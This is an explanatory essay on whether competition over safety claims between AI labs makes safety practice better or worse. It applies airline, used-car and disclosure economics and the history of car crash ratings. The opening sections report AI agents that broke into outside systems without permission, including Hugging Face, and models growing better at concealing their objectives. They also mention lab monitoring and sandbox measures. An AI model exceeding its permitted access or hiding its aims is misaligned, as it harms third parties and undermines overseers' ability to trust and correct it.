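# Does competing on safety claims improve or degrade safety practice at AI labs?

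## What does it mean to compete on safety claims?

In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each announced that it had paused some training after its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had entered outside computer systems without permission. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies appeared to be competing over which was more alert to safety, though neither wanted to slow down so much that customers would leave for a more capable model. Whether such competition changes what AI companies do, or only what they say, is an open question, and answering it requires clear definitions.

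### Terms

A safety claim is a public statement by a firm about how safe its product or conduct is, or how unsafe a rival's is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made one in August 2026 when he told a reporter that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". Tech Brew (2026) presented his remark alongside Anthropic's statement that it saw no need to slow its own training.

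Safety practice is what a firm does to prevent harm: testing, monitoring, staffing, security, delaying a release, and reporting incidents. (An incident is an event in which a product or model caused harm or acted outside its permitted limits, including during testing.) In April 2026, for example, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in which its models learn by trial and error, and it flagged more than a tenth of those environments as faulty. Outsiders know this because the company described it at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The public mostly learns about safety practice through companies' claims like this one, which is much of why the subject is difficult.

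In a safety rivalry, firms compete for customers, staff, investors or political favour by trying to appear safer than each other. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes a case from mid-August in which Anthropic said on a Friday that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and OpenAI announced a pause the following Tuesday.

Safety-washing means presenting a product or firm as safer than its practice warrants, or presenting other work as safety work. It can be done without saying anything false. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) condensed 26 chat models' results on a dozen general ability tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely results on well-known safety tests followed it. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena,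 which ranks models by users' votes. Ordinary ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests behaved much like ability tests. A developer could therefore expect its alignment score to rise just from training a bigger model, and could advertise the rise as progress on safety. The study covers 2024 models and shows that companies had this opportunity, but not that any particular company took it.

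Selective blame means criticizing a rival for a failing without mentioning one's own comparable failings. A developer would be doing this if it condemned a competitor whose agents broke out of a test but didn't mention break-ins by its own agents. Checking the criticism alone will not expose the omission, because every word of it might be true.

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, delays or pauses. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and known risks. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers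 to publish a framework and review it every year, and a system card can satisfy the law's reporting requirements, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims differ in what it would take to show them false. Some are about outcomes, meaning harm itself, such as "fewer injuries". For example, Anthropic searched the records of recent tests it had run inside its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and reported no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. The public most wants this sort of fact, but it is hard to confirm, because a search can find nothing either when the safeguard is strong or when the search is weak. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

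Some safety claims are about process, such as "we test before release". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes several. The company's new monitoring system covers all trial-and-error training, and all tests involving tools, for models above a certain capability. For the most serious alarms, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor with access to the logs could check each of these claims. But a product can still be dangerous when the claims about process are accurate, because the process may not prevent the harm in question.

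Safety frameworks consist largely of commitments of the form "we will pause if X happens". Nobody can test such a claim until the condition is met, and by then the firm may have rewritten it. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, reported that Anthropic had revised its policy so that it would no longer unilaterally hold back a new model merely because it did not yet know how to make the model safe. OpenAI said in August that it was also rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023, but its stated aim was to add safeguards.

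Some safety claims are about a rival. In early 2026, after OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that Anthropic had failed to reach, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to more than 2,000 employees that the OpenAI deal was "80% safety theater", which in the vocabulary above is an accusation of safety-washing. The claim became public only because someone leaked the memo. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* (2026) reported that OpenAI hastily updated its contract. This suggests that outside criticism of the deal had some effect, but not that the memo caused the update. Fortune (2026) also reported a backlash against Amodei from several people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute.

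A lab benefits from bad news about a rival's safety. It therefore has a strong reason to publish what the rival would rather hide, but also to exaggerate, and it usually cannot see what happens inside the other company.

### Rivalry over speed

The same firms also race to release models that are more capable and interrupt customers less. This race can work against competition on safety, even within one company in a single week. Anthropic published its account of the pauses on August 31 and released new versions of its models within days. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the new versions would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and some users' cybersecurity work roughly 60% less often per session. Customers had complained about refusals. Fewer interruptions need not mean less safety, since the old safeguards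 may mostly have stopped harmless requests. But the number of interruptions alone does not show whether a safeguard has become more accurate or just looser.

Safety measures can raise a lab's costs and slow its research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors, and it says that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic says that in the spring of 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and flawed ones got through, a failure unrelated to any rival's safety claims.

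*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critic's close reading of the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their own successors. If he is right, a company may compete in earnest on safety and still cut corners because it is also competing on speed. Competition on safety is therefore not necessarily to blame when a developer's safety practice gets worse. When practice improves, it may improve less than it would have if developers were under less pressure to move fast.

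### Why customers cannot see safety

If customers could observe safety as they observe price, false claims would soon fail and the safer firm could charge more. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, the transport economist Ian Savage uses airlines to explain why they cannot. A passenger can compare fares, timetables and legroom before buying a ticket, but cannot learn the probability of a crash from any one trip. Crashes at a given airline are rare, and they often follow from such unusual circumstances that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline or bad luck. Information about training and maintenance is generally unavailable, and even professionals do not know exactly how these efforts reduce accidents. An airline can judge its own safety better than its passengers can, but it cannot quantify it precisely either. Savage (2021) makes the same point about transport in general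 in *Economics of Transportation Safety*.

AI developers also have a poor view of how safe their own systems are. The earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026 dated from April. The company began the investigation that led to the disclosure in July, after OpenAI reported an incident of its own, so Anthropic apparently did not know about the break-in for about three months. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company admits in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Such measurement already lagged in 2024, when *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* noted that tests of what AI systems can do were better developed than tests of the harm they may cause.

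AI also differs from flying in that passengers share the risk of a crash, while an AI model can harm people who aren't its customers. The victim of OpenAI's agents in July was Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models, and no OpenAI customer had set those agents running. A customer could know a model's risks exactly and still decline to pay extra to protect strangers. Customers do notice the refused requests and interrupted work that caution causes.

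### Other audiences

Developers therefore address their safety claims to several groups besides customers, and these groups want different things.

Staff see more of a firm's practice than outsiders do, so they are harder to fool, and they can leave. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. That summer, more than 1,100 employees of four frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. Amodei evidently saw staff as an audience too, since he accused OpenAI in his memo of "placating employees", according to TechRadar.

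Investors want growth and no disaster that would end it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gives sceptics a reason to examine the timing of their safety claims. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown in June, only days after it had reportedly filed confidentially for its listing. The timing alone cannot show whether the call was marketing or sincere.

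Regulators can punish a false claim. SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how they follow their own frameworks, and requires them to send a state agency regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. A ban on false statements is easier to apply to precise claims than to one like "We take safety seriously", which is too vague to be false. Voters see the least of all these groups, mostly headlines, but they elect the people who write such laws, and a developer benefits from looking more responsible than its competitors when legislators decide whom to restrain.

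### Two hypotheses

On the hopeful view, rivals can check safety claims that customers cannot. A competing developer employs people who know where the weak points are, and it profits from finding them. Once one firm announces that it has adopted a precaution, staff and regulators can ask other firms why they haven't, and the precaution becomes a minimum standard. Part of this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and find break-ins it had not reported. Anthropic also concluded from OpenAI's account that it needed stronger sandboxes. But Anthropic was responding to a candid disclosure, not to a competitor's criticism. A company that feared competitors would use its candour against it might have disclosed less.

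That fear is central to the pessimistic view, on which firms improve what outsiders can see and cut back on the rest. Savage describes how an airline can be tempted to spend less on precautions while still passing for an ordinary carrier and charging the ordinary fare. The savings are immediate, while the accidents come later and at random, so even a very careless airline may have no worse a record for years. An AI developer in that position would rather add a chapter to its system card than another layer to its sandbox. Rivalry makes the problem worse because competitors can use each incident a firm reports against it. Firms then have reason to conceal incidents, and also to criticise rivals without mentioning their own record, since the omission doesn't weaken the attack.

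These views imply different behavior. If rivals discipline each other, precautions should spread between firms, including those that customers and journalists won't see, and firms should keep reporting incidents even after competitors have exploited earlier reports. If rivalry affects only appearances, firms should concentrate their effort on announcements and published policies, report incidents late or in little detail, and avoid criticizing rivals for failings they share. Both views could be true of the same company, for different precautions.

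### What counts as improvement

Competing on safety claims improves safety if it makes practice better or reduces harm compared with what would have happened otherwise. A new policy document is not enough by itself, and neither is a real change that the lab would have made without competitors.

The second condition excludes more cases than one might expect. Anthropic's post of August 31 lists the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work among its improvements. That effort began in early April, before OpenAI had disclosed anything about Hugging Face, so the summer's events did not prompt it. A large developer that publishes a safety framework in 2026 may be obeying SB 53. OpenAI's pause followed an incident of its own and early evidence that a coming model might have dangerous hacking abilities, and either could have been enough to cause it. Some people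 in the industry credited the employees' letter instead. Nobody can observe how August 2026 would have gone without one of the two companies, so the comparison has to come from the timing of changes, firms outside the quarrel, precautions that nobody was arguing about, and industries with longer records.

Harm is in principle a better measure of safety than a lab's practices, but it is often less useful. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and reported incidents increase when a firm looks harder for them, so a developer with more reports may be the more careful one. We therefore have to rely mostly on evidence about practice, which is stronger when there is independent reason to think that a given precaution prevents harm. Practice gets worse if competition moves engineers from safeguards nobody sees to safeguards that make good announcements, or leads a firm to delay an incident report by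 a month, even if every claim the firm published was true.

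## When should safety rivalry make products safer?

In economic theory, competition over safety can make products safer or less safe, depending on what buyers, rivals and the firms themselves can observe. In Savage's model of airline competition, rivalry does not make every airline safer, even though passengers know exactly how safe each one is.

### What safety costs the firm

Let S be the probability that a flight does not crash. An airline pays for safety in two ways. Prevention, such as pilot training and maintenance, costs e(S) per flight, and this cost climbs ever more steeply as S rises. A crash costs the airline D, which covers the aircraft, the compensation that the law makes it pay, higher insurance premiums, and the passengers who later stay away. The expected safety cost of a flight is therefore

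ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D.

More prevention raises the first term and lowers the second, so the total falls at first and then rises. It is lowest where e′(S) = D, when a little more prevention costs as much as it saves in expected crash losses. Suppose a crash would cost the airline $500 million. Cutting the risk of a crash on each flight by one in a million then saves an average of $500 per flight, so the airline should buy any precaution that does this for less than $500 per flight.

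Some precautions save an airline more money than they cost, so it has reason to take them even if passengers never compare safety before they book. Airlines compete on safety through further precautions, which cost more than they save, so an airline needs passengers who will pay the difference.

### Who pays for a safer airline?

Savage writes θ for the loss that a passenger would suffer in a crash, expressed in money. If one airline (H) is safer and dearer than another (L), she is indifferent between them when the extra fare equals the reduction in her expected loss:

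θ = (pH − pL)/(SH − SL).

Suppose the safer of two airlines charges $20 more and its crash risk is lower by one in a million. Only passengers who value avoiding the crash at more than $20 million ($20 divided by one in a million) choose it. If they perceive only half of the difference in risk, the threshold doubles to $40 million. If passengers' values are spread evenly between $10 million and $50 million, the safer airline's share then falls from three quarters to one quarter, although neither airline's safety has changed. To win those passengers back while they still perceive only half of the difference, it would have to halve its premium to $10.

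Airlines also choose their fares with each other in mind. Savage assumes that everyone flies with one of the two, and solves for the fares at which neither airline would want to change its own:

pH = (2cH + cL)/3 + (2θmax − θmin)(SH − SL)/3

pL = (cH + 2cL)/3 + (θmax − 2θmin)(SH − SL)/3

Here c is an airline's cost per passenger, and θmax and θmin are the highest and lowest values that passengers place on avoiding a crash. With the numbers above, and assuming the extra safety costs very little per passenger, the safer airline charges $30 more than its cost and the other charges $10 more, so both make a profit. If they were equally safe and otherwise alike, each would undercut the other until neither made a profit.

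A difference in safety therefore softens price competition, because passengers who care a lot about crashes won't leave the safer airline to save a few dollars. The last term in each formula grows with the gap in safety, and Savage concludes that the two airlines should move as far apart as they can. (If a regulator fixed the fares, the opposite would happen. Each airline would try to match the tastes of the typical passenger, and both would end up equally safe.)

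So with perfect information, competition makes one firm safer and the other less safe, and average safety may rise or fall. Passengers on the less safe airline aren't cheated, because they know the risk and pay less for it. But the profit comes from the safety gap that passengers perceive. If they perceive only half of it, the margins in the example shrink to $15 and $5, and if they perceive none of it, the safer airline gets no return on its safety spending.

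### Conditions for firms to differ in safety

Savage lists six conditions for this outcome. Most of them are in trouble when safety is hard to see.

1. Passengers differ enough in how much they value safety. The highest value has to be roughly twice the lowest, or the less safe airline loses money. Savage knows of no survey that measures this, but he expects it to hold, since people differ about bicycle helmets and worn tyres too.
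2. Passengers know how safe each airline is. This is the condition that fails most plainly.
3. They make sensible use of what they know. Some people assume that a crash will not happen to them, so they notice the higher fare and ignore the lower risk. This can happen even when the facts are public.
4. Competition on other qualities does not get in the way. In practice it does, because schedules and legroom are easier to compare, and a firm that wants to stand out will do better with those.
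5. Airlines know how much safety a given precaution buys. They know only roughly, because most accidents in complex systems follow a chain of failures, and it is difficult to say what removing one layer of defence would do.
6. Regulation leaves the range of choices open. A minimum standard cuts off the lower end whether or not passengers can see safety, and some passengers then pay for more safety than they wanted.

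The fifth condition is that developers can tell how much a precaution reduces risk. A developer that can't may cut the precaution in good faith, especially when the saving is certain and a rival is about to release a better model. Savage calls this involuntary cheating to distinguish it from deliberate cheating, though the harm to customers is the same.

### The market for lemons

If buyers see no difference between firms, better products can disappear from the market. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated this with used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers know only the average quality of the cars on sale, so good and bad cars fetch the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them. This lowers the average, so buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

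In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at only three quarters of p, so nobody buys at any price.

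When customers judge a whole industry by its average safety, a firm that spends more on precautions raises the industry's reputation a little, but it shares that benefit with every competitor and bears the cost alone. A false safety claim lowers the industry's reputation, and competitors share the harm. Akerlof points out that dishonesty drives out honest business as well as hurting the people it deceives. Safety-washing could therefore do harm by making true claims worthless, even if it led no customer to buy the wrong product.

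Taken to the extreme, the argument implies that every airline would lower its safety to the level that minimises its own costs. Savage doubts that real airlines behave this way. Passengers may be unable to rank ordinary airlines by safety, but they can recognise and avoid a notoriously unsafe one. This gives airlines a reason to avoid being among the least safe, but not to be safer than average.

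Akerlof also describes institutions that counteract the problem: guarantees, which move the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying elsewhere; and licences. Guarantees and brand names are weaker when disasters are rare, because few customers are ever disappointed. A guarantee is also worth no more than the firm that issues it.

### When silence is bad news

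The lemons argument assumes that good firms cannot prove they are good. If they can, the conclusion is nearly reversed. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal each one but may not lie. Milgrom showed that buyers will assume anything he withholds is unfavourable, so his best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument a year earlier.

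Suppose ten developers each have a verified safety score, from 1 for the worst to 10 for the best. If none of them publishes, customers assume that each scores about 5.5, the average, so those with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. The silent firms now average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish as well, and the process continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom's model has a single seller, so buyers' suspicion forces disclosure without any competitor.

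Three demanding conditions must hold. Reports must be truthful, perhaps because a demonstration can confirm them or because the law punishes false advertising. Disclosure must cost nothing. Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is withholding something, which in effect means they can verify its claim to have reported everything it knows. The last condition is the hardest to meet for AI safety. A customer who reads a system card cannot tell whether the developer ran ten tests or a hundred, and has no reason to be suspicious when the card omits a test that nobody outside the company knows about.

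In one variation that fits system cards well, Milgrom supposes that buyers can absorb only a few of the facts the seller has. The seller then reports the most favourable ones. Sensible buyers assume that the unreported facts are no better than the worst reported one, so the selection doesn't fool them, but they still learn less than the seller knows. Buyers who don't allow for the selection will think the product safer than it is.

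In a more recent paper, *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2026) models a sender with limited ability to misreport what she has found, and again finds that the audience is as sceptical as it can be. The sender gains when her claims are more verifiable. If this carries over to AI, a developer with good safety practice should want outsiders to be able to check it, and might pay for the checks.

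### Rivals who tell on each other

Few customers are as suspicious as the ones in these models, but competitors might make up for that lack of suspicion. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) analysed cases in which equally informed parties with opposed interests can present verifiable evidence to a decision-maker. If at least one party wants the truth known, whatever it is, even a fairly naive decision-maker will learn it, because each side supplies what the other leaves out. This is the best theoretical case for letting AI developers criticise each other's safety.

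The phrase "whatever the truth happens to be" matters most. A developer wants a rival's flaw known if it has avoided that flaw itself, but if both have it, neither may want customers or legislators to hear of it. Opposed interests in the market as a whole are therefore not enough, because competitors can still share an interest in keeping quiet about a particular fact.

Competition can even reduce what the public learns. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. Each company's drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company decides whether to let patients learn if its drug works well for them. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

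| | Company 2 stays silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 stays silent | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does. A company that reveals the truth about its own drug gains some cautious patients, but it loses most of the patients who would have bought a drug anyway, because they learn that its drug doesn't work for them and take a chance on the other company's. Both companies therefore stay silent, although both would sell more if both revealed the truth.

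The result changes if each company can also reveal the truth about its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and patients learn everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica show more generally that competition never leads to less information than collusion, whatever the firms' preferences, if and only if each firm alone could reveal as much as all of them together.

AI developers meet this condition in part. A developer can buy access to a competitor's released model and test how it behaves, but nobody outside that company can inspect its internal monitoring, sandboxes or unreported incidents. Criticism of a rival's safety should therefore be more informative about how its released products behave than about the practices behind them.

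Two of the model's assumptions make competition look better than it may be in practice. The first is that senders disclose simultaneously. In a longer exchange, each may stay quiet because it expects that disclosing something would prompt others to reveal information it would rather keep hidden. The second is that evidence is free to produce. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, each sender may disclose less because others are disclosing, so adding senders can leave the audience worse off. This is a practical concern for AI labs because thorough safety tests of frontier models are expensive.

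### Effort moves to what is measured

So far we have taken a product's level of safety as given and asked whether buyers learn the truth about it, but rewards also change that level. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure well. Paying workers more for a measured task makes them work harder at it, but also draws their attention away from the others.

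Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and spoken communication to drill the skills on the test. They also mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. In their model, a fixed wage can be best even when some of the work is easy to measure. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention.

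Customers, investors and journalists are in the employer's position when they reward AI developers for visible safety. A developer might have 100 safety engineers, half testing models for the system card and half securing the computers used for training. If a better card wins contracts, the developer may move 20 engineers from security to testing. Its published results would then improve with no change in safety spending, but a break-in or a model's escape would become more likely.

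That conclusion assumes a fixed pool of engineers. Holmstrom and Milgrom concentrate on the case in which the burden on a worker depends only on total effort, which guarantees that tasks compete for that effort. But safety rivalry might lead a developer to hire more people, or work on one task might help with another, as when a team that builds a test for hidden misbehaviour also ends up with a better monitor. Interpreting a visible improvement therefore requires checking what happened to precautions that nobody was rewarding.

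Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating measurable and unmeasurable work into different jobs. In an AI company, this could mean a security team whose budget and promotions do not depend on launches or published scores. They add that an employer can protect a neglected task either by rewarding it or by restricting the activities that compete with it. A rule against releasing a model before a security review would be one such restriction.

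### An AI supply chain

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of economics to AI. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. The chatbot lowers a firm's costs, but it sometimes causes an accident, for instance by giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The firm, not the provider, pays for the accident.

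The provider first decides how much to invest in making the model safe, measured by the amount of safety training data. It then bargains with each firm separately over the access fee. Next, each firm may add safety training of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the firm's own safety data and n is the provider's. The constant a is what would remain with perfect training, b is the cost of imperfect safety, and β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulate. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's particular task less well.

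Competition leads the downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the profits of the whole industry. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, although they are mostly a transfer within the industry. If five firms sell moderately similar products (γ = 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and doubling the safety data halves avoidable accident costs, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm raises its chatbot's safety data to about one and a half times the level that would maximise industry profit.

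Adding competitors can reduce safety, because competition also lowers profits, and firms that sell less gain less from each reduction in cost. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers the safety level each firm chooses by about 17%. Competition can also produce more safety than the industry would like without producing too much. When Tsoy counts customers' gains as well as profits, the competitive level exceeds the best one only if there are enough firms or their products are similar enough.

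The provider's safety work benefits every firm at once, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose the firms are still adding training of their own, the provider captures half of the surplus under a subscription fee, and the benefit of its data grows with the square root of their amount (ρ = 0.5). The provider then invests a quarter of what would be best for the industry. Together, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety work, but each negotiates its fee separately.

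Frontier developers correspond to the provider in this model, so its favourable result about competition does not apply to them. Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which their fees fall but safety investment stays the same. If the same held for frontier developers, rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic would not make models safer. But providers in the basic model have no reputation to lose, and firms know what safety is worth to them. Safety rivalry between developers is largely about reputation, so the model leaves out much of what would drive it.

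Tsoy analyzes only fairly minor errors whose frequency falls smoothly with more training data, and excludes catastrophic risks. An agent breaking into another company's servers is not clearly an error of that kind.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

In all models of buyer choice, buyers pay for their own safety and not for that of outsiders, however well informed they are. In Savage's model, θ measures the passenger's loss from a crash. Harm to people on the ground enters only through D, and only as far as the law makes the airline compensate them. The airline weighs the cost of prevention against D and what passengers will pay for their own safety, while society would also want it to count X, the rest of the loss to people on the ground. If D is $500 million and X is $1.5 billion, a precaution that cuts the risk of a crash by one in a million is worth at least $2,000 per flight to society,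 but the airline will spend only $500 on it, plus what it can recover in fares. The gap is likely to be wider for AI developers, because their incidents can fall entirely on outsiders, as the Hugging Face break-in did.

Liability can move some of X into D. It works badly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth, because bankruptcy then caps what the company pays. Savage notes that an airline close to failure may spend less on prevention for this reason. Tsoy finds that the effect also depends on whether the liability is new or transferred. If a regulator merely transfers part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment doesn't change. New liability adds an incentive to invest, but it also makes the business less profitable, which weakens that incentive.

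Tsoy also points out that total harm can rise even as each use becomes safer, if some harm remains however much a firm invests in safety. This is because safer products are cheaper to operate, so firms sell more of them.

Staff, regulators and voters may care about strangers in a way that customers do not, so a developer competing for their approval has a reason to protect people who will never buy its products. None of these models includes such audiences or the race to release first.

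### What to look for

The theories make predictions that evidence from other industries and from AI can test:

- When an independent body publishes a safety measure that buyers can compare, products should improve on that measure. If firms are only moving effort around, hazards that the measure omits should stay the same or get worse.
- Where buyers cannot compare firms, ordinary competitors should have similar safety records and charge no premium for being safer. Only a notorious firm should lose customers for long.
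- A firm should reveal a rival's failings more readily than its own, and say little about failings they share. Criticism should be more accurate where the critic can test the rival's product.
- After an accident, rivals should gain if buyers judge each firm separately. If buyers know only the industry's average, as in Akerlof's market, the rivals should lose customers too.
- Careful firms should invite outside checks, and a firm that stops publishing should lose trust. If nobody penalises silence, firms should disclose less.
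- Precautions that protect paying customers should advance faster than those that protect strangers, except where staff or the law push the other way.

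## Did safety ratings and safety advertising make cars safer?

Carmakers were advertising safety in the 1950s, but nobody published crash-test results that buyers could compare until 1979. The effect of advertising alone can therefore be seen separately from the effect of independent ratings.

### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its 1956 models with safety features it called Lifeguard Design. Every car had stronger door latches, a mirror backed with plastic, and a steering wheel built to collapse slowly in a crash. Buyers could pay $16 for a padded dashboard and padded sun visors, and another $9 for seat belts. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US government, reports that Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to $21.8 million, and spent a third of it promoting safety. Ford sent dealers brochures showing crashed Fords next to crashed Chevrolets.

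According to Ford, 45% of buyers ordered the padding and one in seven ordered belts. By comparison, 4% had ordered power steering in its first year and 25% automatic transmission. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month had to make 1,000 a day. Another count in Ronan's history puts belts in 11.2% of the cars, still a large change from 1949, when Nash fitted belts to 40,000 cars and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

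General Motors had opposed seat belts. It refused to help pay for Cornell University's crash research, which Ford and Chrysler supported, and its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that advised carmakers in 1955 not to offer belts. By late autumn, with Ford's campaign under way, GM was offering them too. Competition had led GM to adopt a precaution it didn't believe in, but its belts were poor, and buyers couldn't see whether they would hold. Early in 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of belt and found 26 unacceptable, including belts sold as options on GM's Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

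Chevrolet was soon outselling Ford, and in late January 1956 Ford's management told its publicists to play safety down. By late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned safety. Many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell," a phrase quoted in The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*

The sales figures don't support that lesson. Ford's market share rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. This was despite Chevrolet restyling its cars while Ford barely changed its own. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold 200,000 more cars than expected. Critics including Ralph Nader blamed Ford's retreat on GM, whose executives reportedly complained to Ford that talk of crashes would put people off driving. The University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) describes the reasons for the retreat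 as still in dispute.

Ronan's conclusion that safety did sell goes a little too far, since someone who added $16 of padding to a Ford didn't necessarily choose the Ford because of it. A better measure is Ford's questionnaire, in which 14% of buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing the car, though some of them might have bought a Ford anyway. Evidently a substantial minority of buyers would pay for safety in 1956. We can't tell from a single year, which was bad for the whole industry, whether there were enough of them to repay a campaign of that size.

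### Ratings that buyers could compare

From model year 1979, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, ran the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). NHTSA crashed new cars at 35 mph, 5 mph faster than the legal standard required, and published the forces on the dummies. *The New Car Assessment Program* (1995) explains how NHTSA turned these measurements into star ratings from model year 1994. Carmakers get no credit for exceeding a legal standard, because a car either meets it or doesn't, but a published score gives them a result from the regulator to advertise.

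The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by car insurers, began its own tests in 1995. It grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In its first test, a car travelling at 40 mph hits a barrier that overlaps 40% of the car's width on the driver's side. Side-impact tests followed in 2003 and roof-strength tests in 2009.

Scores rose quickly each time. In 2003, only 17% of the vehicles in IIHS's side test earned a good rating, and by 2010 all of those tested did. But rising scores show only that carmakers can pass the test. *Highway Safety*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, doubted that the early NCAP scores were consistent and warned that unreliable results might mislead buyers. It also cautioned that the results applied only to frontal collisions.

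### Do better-rated cars save lives?

Death rates for different models mostly reflect who drives them. A fast car that young men like will have a high death rate however well it protects them. Kahane (1994) avoided this problem in *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* by studying crashes between two cars. Both drivers are in the same collision, so it hardly matters how carefully either was driving beforehand. He found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore belts and NCAP had tested both models or close equivalents. He adjusted for the cars' weights and the drivers' age and sex.

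In 125 of these collisions, one model had subjected the dummy's chest to more than 56 g (56 times the acceleration of gravity) in the NCAP test and the other to 56 g or less. Eighty drivers died in the worse-scoring cars, compared with 68.2 expected from car weight and driver age and sex alone. In the better-scoring cars, 74 died, compared with 77.6 expected. The relative risk in the better-scoring cars was therefore (74/77.6)/(80/68.2) = 0.81, a reduction of 19%. Kahane chose the 56 g boundary because it gave the largest difference for a sample of about that size, which exaggerates the effect. But other boundaries also gave significant differences, and combining the head, chest and leg scores gave a reduction of 20 to 25%.

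*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found a larger effect for the first IIHS test. In head-on crashes, the odds of death were 74% lower for drivers of good-rated vehicles than for drivers of poor-rated ones, but the confidence interval ran from 28% to 91%. For all crashes between two similar vehicles, the difference was 34% and not statistically significant. IIHS's *About our tests* gives 46% for head-on crashes, based on 14 years of data, so the early estimate was probably too high.

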